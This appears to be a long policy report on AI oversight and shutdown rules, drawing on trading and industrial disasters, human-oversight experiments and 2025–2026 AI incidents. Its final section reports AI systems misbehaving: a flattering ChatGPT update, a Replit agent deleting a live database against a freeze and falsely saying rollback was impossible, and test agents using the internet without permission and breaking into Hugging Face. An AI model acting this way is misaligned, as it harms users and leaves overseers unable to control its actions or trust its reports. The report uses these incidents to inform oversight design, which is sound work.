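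The text of the rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), combines several forms of requirement. Brokers need controls "reasonably designed" to prevent erroneous or duplicate orders and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. These are outcomes, but the rule also requires brokers to achieve them by rejecting the orders before they reach the market. It adds mechanisms, such as sending surveillance staff an immediate report of each trade. Its management requirements are that brokers keep a written description of their controls, review them at least once a year and have their chief executive certify them. The rule relies on automatic blocks and does not require a stop button. It lets brokers choose the size of the limits, as long as they are "appropriate".

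### Why Knight Capital's controls did not stop the loss

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares, had been subject to the whole rule for eight months when its software failed on 1 August 2012. The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

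Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that stopped this function when an order was complete, and did not retest the function. In late July 2012 a technician copied new code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. On the eighth server, that setting still started Power Peg, which no longer stopped when an order was complete.

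In about the first 45 minutes after the market opened, the router made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks while processing 212 customer orders, a rate of nearly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of roughly $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning them. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

Knight had plenty of controls, as the table shows.

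| Control at Knight | Why it did not stop the loss |
|---|---|
| Checks for erroneous orders in three systems, including the one that customers used | They came before the router, and the error arose inside it |
| Cap on how far an order's price could be from the market price | It did not apply to orders received before the market opened, which included the 212 |
| $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected | Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders |
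| Screen showing the firm's positions | It gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when volumes were high |
| Automatic shutdown when losses exceeded a limit | It covered only certain strategies of one trading group |
| 97 automatic emails mentioning an error, sent before the market opened | Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them |
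| Yearly review and the chief executive's certificate | Reviewers did not consider a fault in the router, and the certificate confirmed only that Knight had "processes" to comply |

The SEC found that Knight lacked a control at the last point before orders left the firm, such as a comparison of orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. That comparison would have caught the error almost at once. Knight also had no automatic block on orders that would take the whole firm over a capital limit, although the rule required one. Because Knight broke the rule, its failure is weak evidence of how well full compliance would have worked, but it does show how a firm can wrongly believe that it complies. Knight's compliance staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended. Employees disagreed about whether some of the written procedures required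 them to evaluate a control or only to confirm that it existed.

Knight's senior staff saw large positions building up as soon as the market opened, but they could not quickly tell where the positions came from because the account held shares from several sources. Knight had no procedure for when technicians should disconnect a faulty system from the market, and they tried to repair the router while it was still trading. Even with an excellent off switch, Knight could still have lost hundreds of millions of dollars before anyone decided to use it, and a time limit that starts only with the command to stop would not have covered that delay.

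In one attempted repair, technicians made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This returned them to an earlier state that still contained the old Power Peg function, which started there too. A rule on rollback therefore needs to require a tested earlier state, since a firm may have changed the surrounding systems after saving it.

Very little of the trading could be reversed. Daily Maverick reported that the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, whose prices had moved at least 30% from the open. According to WatersTechnology's *SEC Outlines Tech Roundtable Agenda*, the SEC refused to reverse the faulty trades, and rivals and fellow brokers in effect bailed Knight out in exchange for shares. The SEC had good reason to refuse, because other people had bought and sold in good faith. Its chair, Mary Schapiro, said in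 a statement summarised in CMS's *SEC* (2012) that clear rules about which trades could be cancelled had given the market certainty. An AI agent's contracts and payments also involve other parties, so a right to undo them would take something away from those people.

In the first case under the rule, Knight paid a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013), which was under 3% of what the accident had already cost it. Knight had an obvious motive to protect its own money and still failed to look for the fault, though theorists often assume that firms know how to prevent harm and lack only the motivation. Nine months before the accident, it had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks traded on leftover test data, and it had fixed that problem without examining its controls as a whole.

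### Kill switches after Knight

Regulators and exchanges responded by asking for off switches. Within about two weeks, Australia's regulator proposed one for runaway trading programs, according to the Los Angeles Times article *SEC may take stock market tip from Australia* (2012). Flanagan's *Exchanges Bank on ‘Kill Switches’ to Prevent Future Trading Knightmares* (2012) reported that a kill switch was also a main proposal from an SEC meeting with the industry that October. Some of these switches would belong to the exchanges, so that someone outside the failing firm could cut it off.

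Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires trading firms to be able to cancel some or all of their "unexecuted orders" at once in an emergency. Although the article is headed "Kill functionality", it requires only the ability and lets the firm choose how to provide it. Cancelling unexecuted orders would not have recovered Knight's 4 million trades, which had already gone through, or stopped the router from sending new orders.

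Other articles of the regulation fill these gaps. The most useful ones for a failure like Knight's are the following:

- A firm must be able to shut down a trading program without causing disorder in the market, and must test its continuity arrangements every year.
- It must be able to tell which program, trader or client each order came from.
- Its monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds of the event.
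- After a set number of repeated executions, the system must switch itself off until a designated person turns it back on.

Automatic shutdown would have made the biggest difference to Knight. At Knight's average pace, an alert after five seconds would have come after about 7,400 trades and $850,000 in losses, and people would then have had to read it and act on it. If the router had instead switched itself off after 10,000 trades, it would have stopped in about seven seconds, with a loss of a little over $1 million if losses built up evenly. However, the regulation leaves the number to the firm, and a limit on total trades would have to allow for a busy day. A limit on trades per customer order would have been easier to set, because the router made 19,000 for each.

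An error at Citigroup in London tested these kinds of controls on 2 May 2022, when Britain still applied the EU rules it had kept after leaving. A trader who meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million entered one worth $444 billion. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that the order system produced 711 warnings, showed only 18 lines at a time, and let the trader override most of the warnings without reading them all. Automatic blocks that nobody could override stopped $255 billion of the basket, according to Britain's other financial regulator, the FCA. The London desk had no such block on the basket's total value, although Citigroup's New York desk did.

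Like the warnings, Citigroup's staff and systems for monitoring trades failed to stop the order. One risk team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. Another team, covering for colleagues on leave, did not react to 284 alerts about oversized orders. The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order about 15 minutes after entering it. By then the bank had sold $1.4 billion of shares, less than 1% of what had passed the blocks. The trading program was designed to spread its sales over the rest of the day, so even a late cancellation prevented most of the damage. Fifteen minutes was a long time in both cases, but Knight's router did not limit its pace in this way. The two British regulators fined Citigroup a total of about £62 million.

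Most trading firms now appear to have the required controls on orders before they reach the market. In the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), all ten firms in the sample had adequate ones. Weaknesses were more common in testing, documentation and the technical knowledge of compliance staff, and some firms' self-assessments omitted parts of the regulation. This suggests that requiring a mechanism can get firms to install it, but that their ability to judge it develops more slowly. The review does not measure how many losses the controls prevented.

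The strongest lesson for AI agents is that a system that can take hundreds of irreversible actions a second needs automatic limits, because a person can stop only the actions it hasn't yet taken. Stock orders must pass through a limited number of exchanges, where someone else can block them. Most AI agents lack such a checkpoint. An agent might send emails, edit files and call dozens of outside services, and no single operator can block all of these actions. Knight's router also just repeated a faulty instruction and did not react to the people trying to stop it, whereas a more capable agent might find another way to continue its task.

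### Piper Alpha and the safety case

On 6 July 1988, gas leaked and exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the British sector of the North Sea, and 167 people died. British offshore rules at the time relied heavily on prescribed equipment, which government inspectors checked, and an inspector had visited the platform in June.

The crew had set the platform's fire pumps to manual start to protect divers in the water, and nobody managed to start them after the explosion. A permit system was meant to stop workers from using equipment under repair, but the night crew started a pump without knowing that the day crew had removed its safety valve. Two neighbouring platforms kept sending oil into a shared pipeline after their managers knew of the fire. All these platforms could be shut down, but the managers were reluctant to halt production because it was expensive and they were unsure of their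 authority. A shutdown rule for AI has to establish in advance who has the authority to order a shutdown, especially when one firm's agent depends on another's.

A public inquiry led by the judge Lord Cullen recommended in 1990 that each operator be required to argue, with evidence, that its installation was safe. Nuclear and chemical plants on land already had similar duties. Regulations made in 1992 required operators to submit such an argument, called a safety case, and the Health and Safety Executive had to accept it before an installation could operate. The operator had to identify every hazard that could cause a major accident and show that it would reduce the risks to "the lowest level that is reasonably practicable".

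This combines a broad outcome requirement with a management requirement, but regulators also set some precise targets. For example, each platform needed a refuge where the crew could survive for a stated time, and a fire or explosion should cause the refuge to fail within that time no more than about once in 1,000 years. That target has a time limit and a probability, as a precise shutdown requirement would, although an operator can only predict how often such a rare event will happen and cannot demonstrate it.

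Evaluators have had trouble isolating the effect of safety cases, because Britain also gave offshore safety to a new regulator and companies changed their practices after the disaster. Between 2004 and 2007, the Health and Safety Executive inspected nearly 100 offshore installations, all of which needed an accepted safety case. It found that maintenance of safety-critical equipment varied widely, even between platforms owned by the same company, and that managers often did not understand the state of their equipment.

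A safety case can also become a formality that misses real dangers. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Contractors and officials had finished a safety case for that type of aircraft shortly before. An independent review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that they had missed the danger, partly because they assumed from the start that an aircraft with such a long record was safe. Anyone writing a safety case for an AI system that has run for a year without trouble could make the same assumption.

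American meat inspection went through a comparable change in 1997, when processors began to write their own plans for identifying contamination risks and monitoring the critical points. May reports that many government inspectors lacked the training in microbiology to judge these plans. One plant had repeated problems from January 2001 until the summer of 2002, when its owner, ConAgra, recalled 19 million pounds of meat linked to an outbreak of *E. coli*. Inspectors also tested samples for salmonella against an enforceable limit, which was a useful safeguard because a convincing plan was not enough by itself. A regulator that accepts a written case that an AI system can be shut down could likewise insist on occasionally giving the shutdown command itself.

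Safety cases suit AI in one important way, because they make the developer explain why its controls would work together, which Knight's separate controls failed to do. But an AI system, unlike an offshore platform, may behave differently when it is inspected. A platform also usually changes slowly enough for its safety case to stay roughly accurate between revisions, whereas a developer may replace a model within months and a deployer can connect it to a new tool in an afternoon. The invoice company would have to revise its case each time it gave the agent another permission.

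## What experiments with human overseers show

The control lawmakers require most often is a person who must approve an AI system's actions or may override them. The Citigroup trader who overrode hundreds of warnings in 2022 had that kind of power, but controlled experiments are better evidence than one incident of how people in general use it. Most of these experiments suggest that people who can reject things still approve many that they should refuse.

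Automation bias explains part of this. Besides following a machine's wrong advice, an overseer may miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from July 2026, cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made such errors about 55% of the time, although they had the information to catch them. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, point out that it is rational to attend to other things when a system nearly always works. Overseers grow careless when nothing goes wrong for a while, so a more reliable system can have a less attentive overseer.

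### Green's argument and the reply to it

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidelines and manuals that call for human oversight. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, and some leave the final decision to a person's discretion. Others demand "meaningful" oversight by someone who can override the algorithm, understands it and does not depend on it. Green argues that they all assume people can provide the oversight these policies call for, and that the great majority of the evidence suggests they can't.

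A firm or agency can get round a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a nominal reviewer. Giving people discretion over how to use a system's output often makes decisions worse. London police judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges frequently overrode algorithmic recommendations to release defendants, and so detained more people. Explanations can increase people's trust in wrong advice, and automation bias, the tendency to defer to automated systems, persists despite training and explicit instructions to check.

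Green argues that oversight rules do harm because they make bad algorithms seem safe to adopt and they shift the blame to junior staff. Green would require an agency to publish evidence that its overseers improve decisions, and to get public approval, before it uses an algorithm.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, cite a review of more than 100 studies with similar findings. People working with AI performed worse than the better of the two would have done alone. The combination lost accuracy in decision tasks and when the AI was better than the people to begin with. But a regulator doesn't need the combination to match the better of the two. An overseer who slightly lowers the average quality of hiring decisions but catches the year's one disastrous error may be well worth having. Still, the review suggests that careless overriding does more harm as AI improves.

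Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed, since operators have caught machines' errors in some settings. Green also mentions a child-welfare agency whose staff overrode many of a screening tool's mistakes. Sterz and colleagues argue that success depends on meeting their four conditions for an effective overseer: power to act, access to information, self-control and fitting intentions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* separates three levels of ambition: taking over when a system fails, detecting its errors, and doing better together than either person or machine could alone. Green's evidence mostly concerns the last two, which are much harder than taking over from an agent that has visibly crashed.

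Both sides agree that appointing an overseer is not enough. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues conclude in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report on a 2025 research seminar, that oversight becomes effective only through repeated evaluation and redesign. The two sides disagree about what to do before there is evidence that oversight works. Green would keep the algorithm out of use, while Langer, Dachselt and colleagues' approach assumes that a firm can start with imperfect oversight and improve it. Requiring the evidence first, as Green does, is safer for decisions that nobody can reverse.

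### Refusing an agent's actions

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) gave 113 Americans who do not work in software a simulated day with an AI assistant. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport, and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass. Participants could refuse, and they had most of the information they needed because each request described the action in plain language, including any amount or recipient. Yan compared three arrangements.

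| Arrangement | Participants | Requests per person | Unnecessary actions blocked | Total time per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 34 | 18 | 60% | 142 seconds |
| A model allows some actions and refers the rest to the person | 44 | 10 | 54% | 120 seconds |
| The person sets rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 35 | 10.9 | 40% | 129 seconds |

People who approved every action spent about eight seconds on each and let through nearly three of the seven unnecessary ones. People who set rules in advance did worst, mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unnecessary actions that came up. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control.

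Some participants may have welcomed an action that Yan counted as unnecessary. Nearly 90% of those asked to approve each action allowed a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Excluding that call, they let through about a third of the unnecessary actions instead of 40%. Yan also recruited some of the people in the third group separately, so the comparison with that group is not fully randomized.

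In the second arrangement, the model referred all seven unnecessary actions to the person, along with only three of the eleven necessary ones. Blocking every action the model referred would have stopped all seven unnecessary ones, but the people approved 46% of them. The model judged each action only once, in one scripted day, which is too little to establish that models are better reviewers in general. But getting fewer requests, most of them about real problems, evidently did not make people refuse more often.

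### Checking work that looks finished

Reviewing finished work can be harder than approving a proposed action, because the screen may show no sign of the error. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people aged 19 to 35 each completed six programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that an automatic check exposed, and in two it had a fault that the check missed. The researchers warned participants beforehand that code could pass the check and still be wrong. Participants had ample power to act, since they could read, test and change the code. The experiment tested whether they would obtain the information they needed.

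Participants caught 10 of 36 hidden faults in the first round (28%). They then saw how their solutions had performed, and caught 18 of 35 in the second round (51%). Feedback or practice may explain the improvement, but the study had no comparison group to separate the two. When participants missed a hidden fault, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five in 79% of cases, so a firm can't find out whether its reviewers are effective by asking them.

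Programming skill mattered more than familiarity with AI. Beginners resolved 17% of the hidden faults and advanced programmers resolved 57%, although these groups had only six and seven people. Those who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did. Participants spent 10.8 minutes per task when they resolved the fault and 5.8 minutes when they didn't. They presumably spent some of the extra time repairing the code, so the difference doesn't prove that a slower reviewer would catch more faults.

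A visible failure made people more careful, but this small sample suggests that the effect can fade after a single success. People caught 12 of 24 hidden faults in the task immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) concludes that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, and need to supervise the work as it happens. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a request for approval as "notification rather than control" if it comes after the agent has already done something irreversible, because the overseer has no power to act on the information.

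### Overseers with other priorities

An overseer also has to want to prevent the harm. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. About a third had no AI, a third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The screen showed how each characteristic affected the AI's grade. The researchers also told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

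The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one, though they followed neither very closely. Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. This weak influence still changed who got the job or the loan. Without AI, the professionals favoured women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the discriminatory AI they were biased against women. The fair AI did not reduce their bias about nationality.

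These professionals disagreed with the AI nearly half the time and still passed on its bias, which is a reason not to judge oversight by how often people override the system. Green notes that some official guidance treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decision is really automatic.

The participants could choose and had been plainly warned about the problem, so the experiment mainly tested their intentions. Their pay depended on how well the chosen applicant had performed in an earlier exercise, and they earned nothing for being fair. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair. Sterz and colleagues describe the same conflict for an HR manager who must both find the best candidates and prevent unfairness. The employer with 2,000 applications creates this conflict if it asks its recruiter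 to oversee the ranking tool and fill the post quickly.

### Acting under pressure

Sterz and colleagues use "self-control" to mean the ability to decide on an action and carry it out. The best-known relevant experiment comes from *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016). Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Tech Research Institute had a robot guide each participant to a room, and then they set off fire alarms and artificial smoke. All 26 participants followed the robot's directions, although half of them had watched it navigate badly a few minutes earlier.

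The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that the researchers could stop people following the robot only by having it make mistakes during the emergency itself. Even then, some people followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture. However, the participants were university students who may have guessed they were safe or thought the experiment required them to follow. The result shows how little a robot's earlier failure can affect people's behaviour, but it can't show whether people in real danger would also follow the robot.

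*Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on drone oversight, reports that participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the drone's crash, than those who had one. These findings describe participants' feelings, not their performance. But if people who cannot change anything stop trying to understand what is happening, a firm that gives its overseers a useless button may also make them less attentive.

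### What helps an overseer

Researchers have suggested many ways to improve oversight, but few have strong evidence behind them.

| Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Explaining the AI's output | Studies cited by Green found no improvement in how people used predictions, and sometimes more trust in wrong ones. Gaudeul and colleagues displayed explanations, and the AI's bias still influenced decisions. |
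| More time | Dissanayake and colleagues found that people who resolved hidden faults had spent longer, but did not vary the time allowed. Sterz and colleagues expect time pressure to reduce both information and power to act. |
| Fewer decisions | Yan's participants blocked no more unnecessary actions with 10 requests than with 18. |
| Training | Sterz and colleagues cite research in which practice with a system's errors helped people spot later ones. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training. |
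| Exposure to known errors | Dissanayake and colleagues found better detection straight after a visible failure, but not after an intervening success. |
| Judging the case before seeing the AI's advice | Sterz and colleagues report that making people think first partly counters the pull of the advice, though people accept the system less. |
| Accountability | Sterz and colleagues expect it to make overseers more careful, but also to discourage overrides if each one requires a report. |

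The poor record of explanations is a problem for the AI Act, because Article 14 relies heavily on overseers being able to understand a system and interpret its output. Understanding may be necessary, but a developer that supplies a clear explanation has not shown that overseers will use it to catch mistakes.

Training probably works best when it resembles the job. A clerk who regularly sees forged invoices learns what they look like, whereas general advice to be careful is easy to forget. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports a smaller success from an American hiring experiment, where bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test designed to reveal unconscious prejudice.

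Planting known errors in ordinary work looks more promising, because it combines practice, feedback and a reason to stay alert. It would also give an inspector something to measure. But if the effect fades as quickly as it did in the coding experiment, a firm would have to plant errors often. One false invoice for every 20 real ones would add 100 a day to the invoice agent's 2,000, and the reviewer is already short of time. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends two less demanding steps, telling overseers when to override the AI and showing them data on their own performance.

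### Loss of skill

The experiments above lasted minutes or hours, but an overseer may do the job for years. If the AI does most of the work, the person may lose the knowledge needed to check it. The clearest sign comes from colonoscopy, where doctors use AI to help find bowel growths that could become cancerous.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so it can't establish that AI caused the fall. The patients may have differed between the two periods, for example. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may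 lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that other factors might explain the findings.

A Norwegian trial then found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found growths of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of patients before they used AI and 27.2% after it was taken away, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Less experienced doctors found more while using AI, but the improvement did not clearly last.

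The Norwegian study planned its comparison in advance and covered more procedures, so it is somewhat stronger evidence. But it had few doctors, did not assign the periods at random and used a different measure of success. Three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies after losing access to the AI. It is therefore still unclear whether overseers lose their skills, and the answer could differ between a doctor who still performs every examination and a clerk who no longer processes any invoices.

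The World Economic Forum article proposes that overseers regularly practice without AI, as pilots do without autopilot, and demonstrate that they can override the system. Requiring practice is a reasonable precaution even if the evidence is uncertain, because it adds little burden and shows whether overseers can still do the job.

### What a rule can ask of a reviewer

Most of this evidence comes from artificial checking tasks, a limitation that *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds across the field. Participants were often young and risked little, so real overseers with careers at stake may take more care. But real overseers also usually see far fewer errors. Seven of Yan's 18 actions were unnecessary, and two-thirds of the coding tasks contained a fault. An overseer who sees one forged invoice in 10,000 has much more opportunity to grow careless.

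The AI in these experiments was also often weaker than the best systems of late 2026. Gaudeul and colleagues used simple statistical models, and the robot was clumsy by design. Stronger systems make fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes are probably harder to notice, and the overseer is less likely to be better informed than the system.

A rule that requires a reviewer gives that person the power to refuse, which is one of the four conditions. A drafter can add requirements for the others, such as enough time, relevant expertise and pay that doesn't depend on fast approvals. These would help the reviewer, but Yan's participants had clear information and unlimited time and still allowed many actions they didn't need to allow.

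An outcome requirement would instead set a detection rate, such as requiring reviewers to catch 95% of serious faults. The advanced programmers in the coding experiment caught 57%. If their misses were independent, two such reviewers would together catch about 82% and four about 97%. But people tend to miss the same faults. Participants resolved the hidden fault in one task 75% of the time and in another only 8%. Even if four reviewers worked independently, each with an 8% chance of catching that second fault, the chance that at least one would catch it is only 28%.

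The requirement is even harder to meet at high volume. If a company's agents wrote 500 similar pieces of code a day, checking each piece once at 10.8 minutes would take 90 hours, the daily work of more than eleven full-time reviewers. Checking each piece four times would take 45 reviewers, and the company would still miss most of the hardest faults. The 10.8 minutes include time spent working with the agent and making repairs, so checking alone might be quicker. No experiment described here shows people reviewing AI's work both accurately and at that scale.

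A company can reduce the review it needs by letting the agent act alone where the result is easy to reverse, and by blocking some actions automatically. Its best reviewers could then concentrate on the few actions that are dangerous or permanent. Because people cannot approve every step as agents take on longer tasks, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends placing human decisions at defined points, according to risk and reversibility, and relaxing approval requirements for agents that prove reliable. The people handling the remaining approvals would then hardly ever see an error, so the company would have to keep checking that they can still recognise one.

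## What happened when AI systems had to be stopped or reversed

Researchers know where the errors are when they run an experiment with overseers, but in a real event someone has to notice that an AI system has gone wrong before anyone can stop it or repair the damage. The public records of four events from 2025 and 2026 are detailed enough to date most of these steps.

### A flattering update to ChatGPT

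Over 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company watched early use over the weekend and was sure by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to quickly reduce the worst of the sycophantic behaviour. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults.

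OpenAI needed about three days to recognise that an update had made its model sycophantic, and one day to complete the rollback. It might have avoided the problem, because some of its expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update despite their doubts because it had no test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it.

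This was close to the easiest possible rollback, because OpenAI ran every copy of the model itself and still had the version people had been using the week before. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and restoring the old version could not withdraw the advice that some of them had already taken.

The rollback left in place the review process that had missed the fault, so it was not a lasting correction either. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release.

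### A deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, whose platform lets people create software by describing it. After about nine days, the agent deleted the app's live database. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze" to prevent such changes, and that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

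Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction. The agent still had permission to delete the database, so nothing outside the agent enforced the freeze. According to SFist (2025), Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible" and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones. With that separation, a freeze no longer depends on the agent following instructions.

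Lemkin made the deletion public on 18 July. The agent had wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, described a feature that returns an app and its database to an earlier checkpoint. According to Vanlightly, an engineer who wrote about the case, Lemkin ignored the agent's advice, ran the rollback and got the data back. But according to a Fast Company interview with Masad, quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, Replit recovered the data.

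According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, the agent had also reportedly produced fake data and false test results. A user who asks an agent whether its mistake is reversible is relying on the system that has just failed. A rule on rollback should let overseers find out what is recoverable without asking the agent.

Lemkin could recover his data because the agent deleted it inside Replit's platform, which kept earlier versions. If the agent had instead emailed something false to the 1,200 executives, restoring an earlier version would not have recalled the emails.

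### A stop that waited on detection

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, with several safeguards deliberately switched off. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Agents running on these models reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and from *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026).

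| Date | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents sending each other messages and using the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July alerts did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about the agents | On-call staff investigated and advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashed an internal service, and a second alert followed | Staff took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
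| 7–8 July | Agents regained internet access | OpenAI had just restarted the tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face stopped them on its own systems and announced the attack on 16 July |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led OpenAI to connect its agents to the attack | OpenAI stopped the running tests, then blocked the test altogether |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI found one more copy of a model from the same family | Staff had reported the whole family shut down by 23 July, and shut down the extra copy on 29 July |

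OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test on 27 June, two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but they misjudged the alert when they reviewed it. A rule requiring OpenAI to stop a test within one minute of a command would have made no difference, because nobody gave the command for another three weeks.

Stopping an AI system can fail if the problem behind the stop isn't corrected. In early July, OpenAI stopped its tests, closed the weaknesses it had found and restarted two days later, but the agents were back on the internet within about a day. A stop rule should therefore also settle who may restart a system and what they have to show first.

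OpenAI has since begun to write clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is an improvement because uncertainty now leads to a pause, whereas in June it let the test continue. The company wants to eventually make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems.

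OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but had not been running them on these tests. It reports that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. However, OpenAI has used what it learned since the incident to make those monitors better at catching this behaviour, so the result is weak evidence that they would catch a different kind of incident.

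Hugging Face had no power over the models and did not know whose they were, but it stopped them on its own systems by closing the flaws they had used, revoking stolen credentials and rebuilding the affected machines (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). OpenAI's first public statement (2026) confirmed that Hugging Face had done this before the two companies were in contact. Some of the harm was permanent because the models had copied private data into a public dataset, and deleting the dataset would not remove any copies already downloaded.

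The last row of the table shows a problem for shutdown rules. OpenAI ran all these models on computers it controlled, yet it found another copy ten days after it first stopped the tests. It had widened the stop in stages, so the ten days do not measure how quickly it responded to a single order. But a firm without a complete list of its running copies can't confirm that it has shut a model down.

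### An order that switched off too much

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order about its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

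Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls the practical effect a global kill switch.

Willison (2026), a user, timed the withdrawal with a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model answered just before 9:58 p.m. and was unavailable at 9:59, which was 4 hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived and about three hours after a 90-minute deadline would have passed. Other users may have lost access earlier or later, and the figure includes the time Anthropic spent deciding what to do. Still, the case shows that a developer that runs every copy of a model can withdraw it worldwide in an evening.

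The stop left Anthropic's other models working, and the error message in Willison's log recommended one of them. But everyone lost Fable 5, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. CEPA, a foreign policy research centre, points out that the withdrawal also hurt people using the models to defend computer systems. Legion, a legal technology company, sued the government because its Canadian teams had lost access, although a stop limited to the people the order covered would presumably have cut them off too.

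A limited group of vetted users regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. The department lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day. Whether the danger justified 19 days without Fable 5 remains disputed. In Rozenshtein's summary, the government said that a trusted partner had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could make it a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

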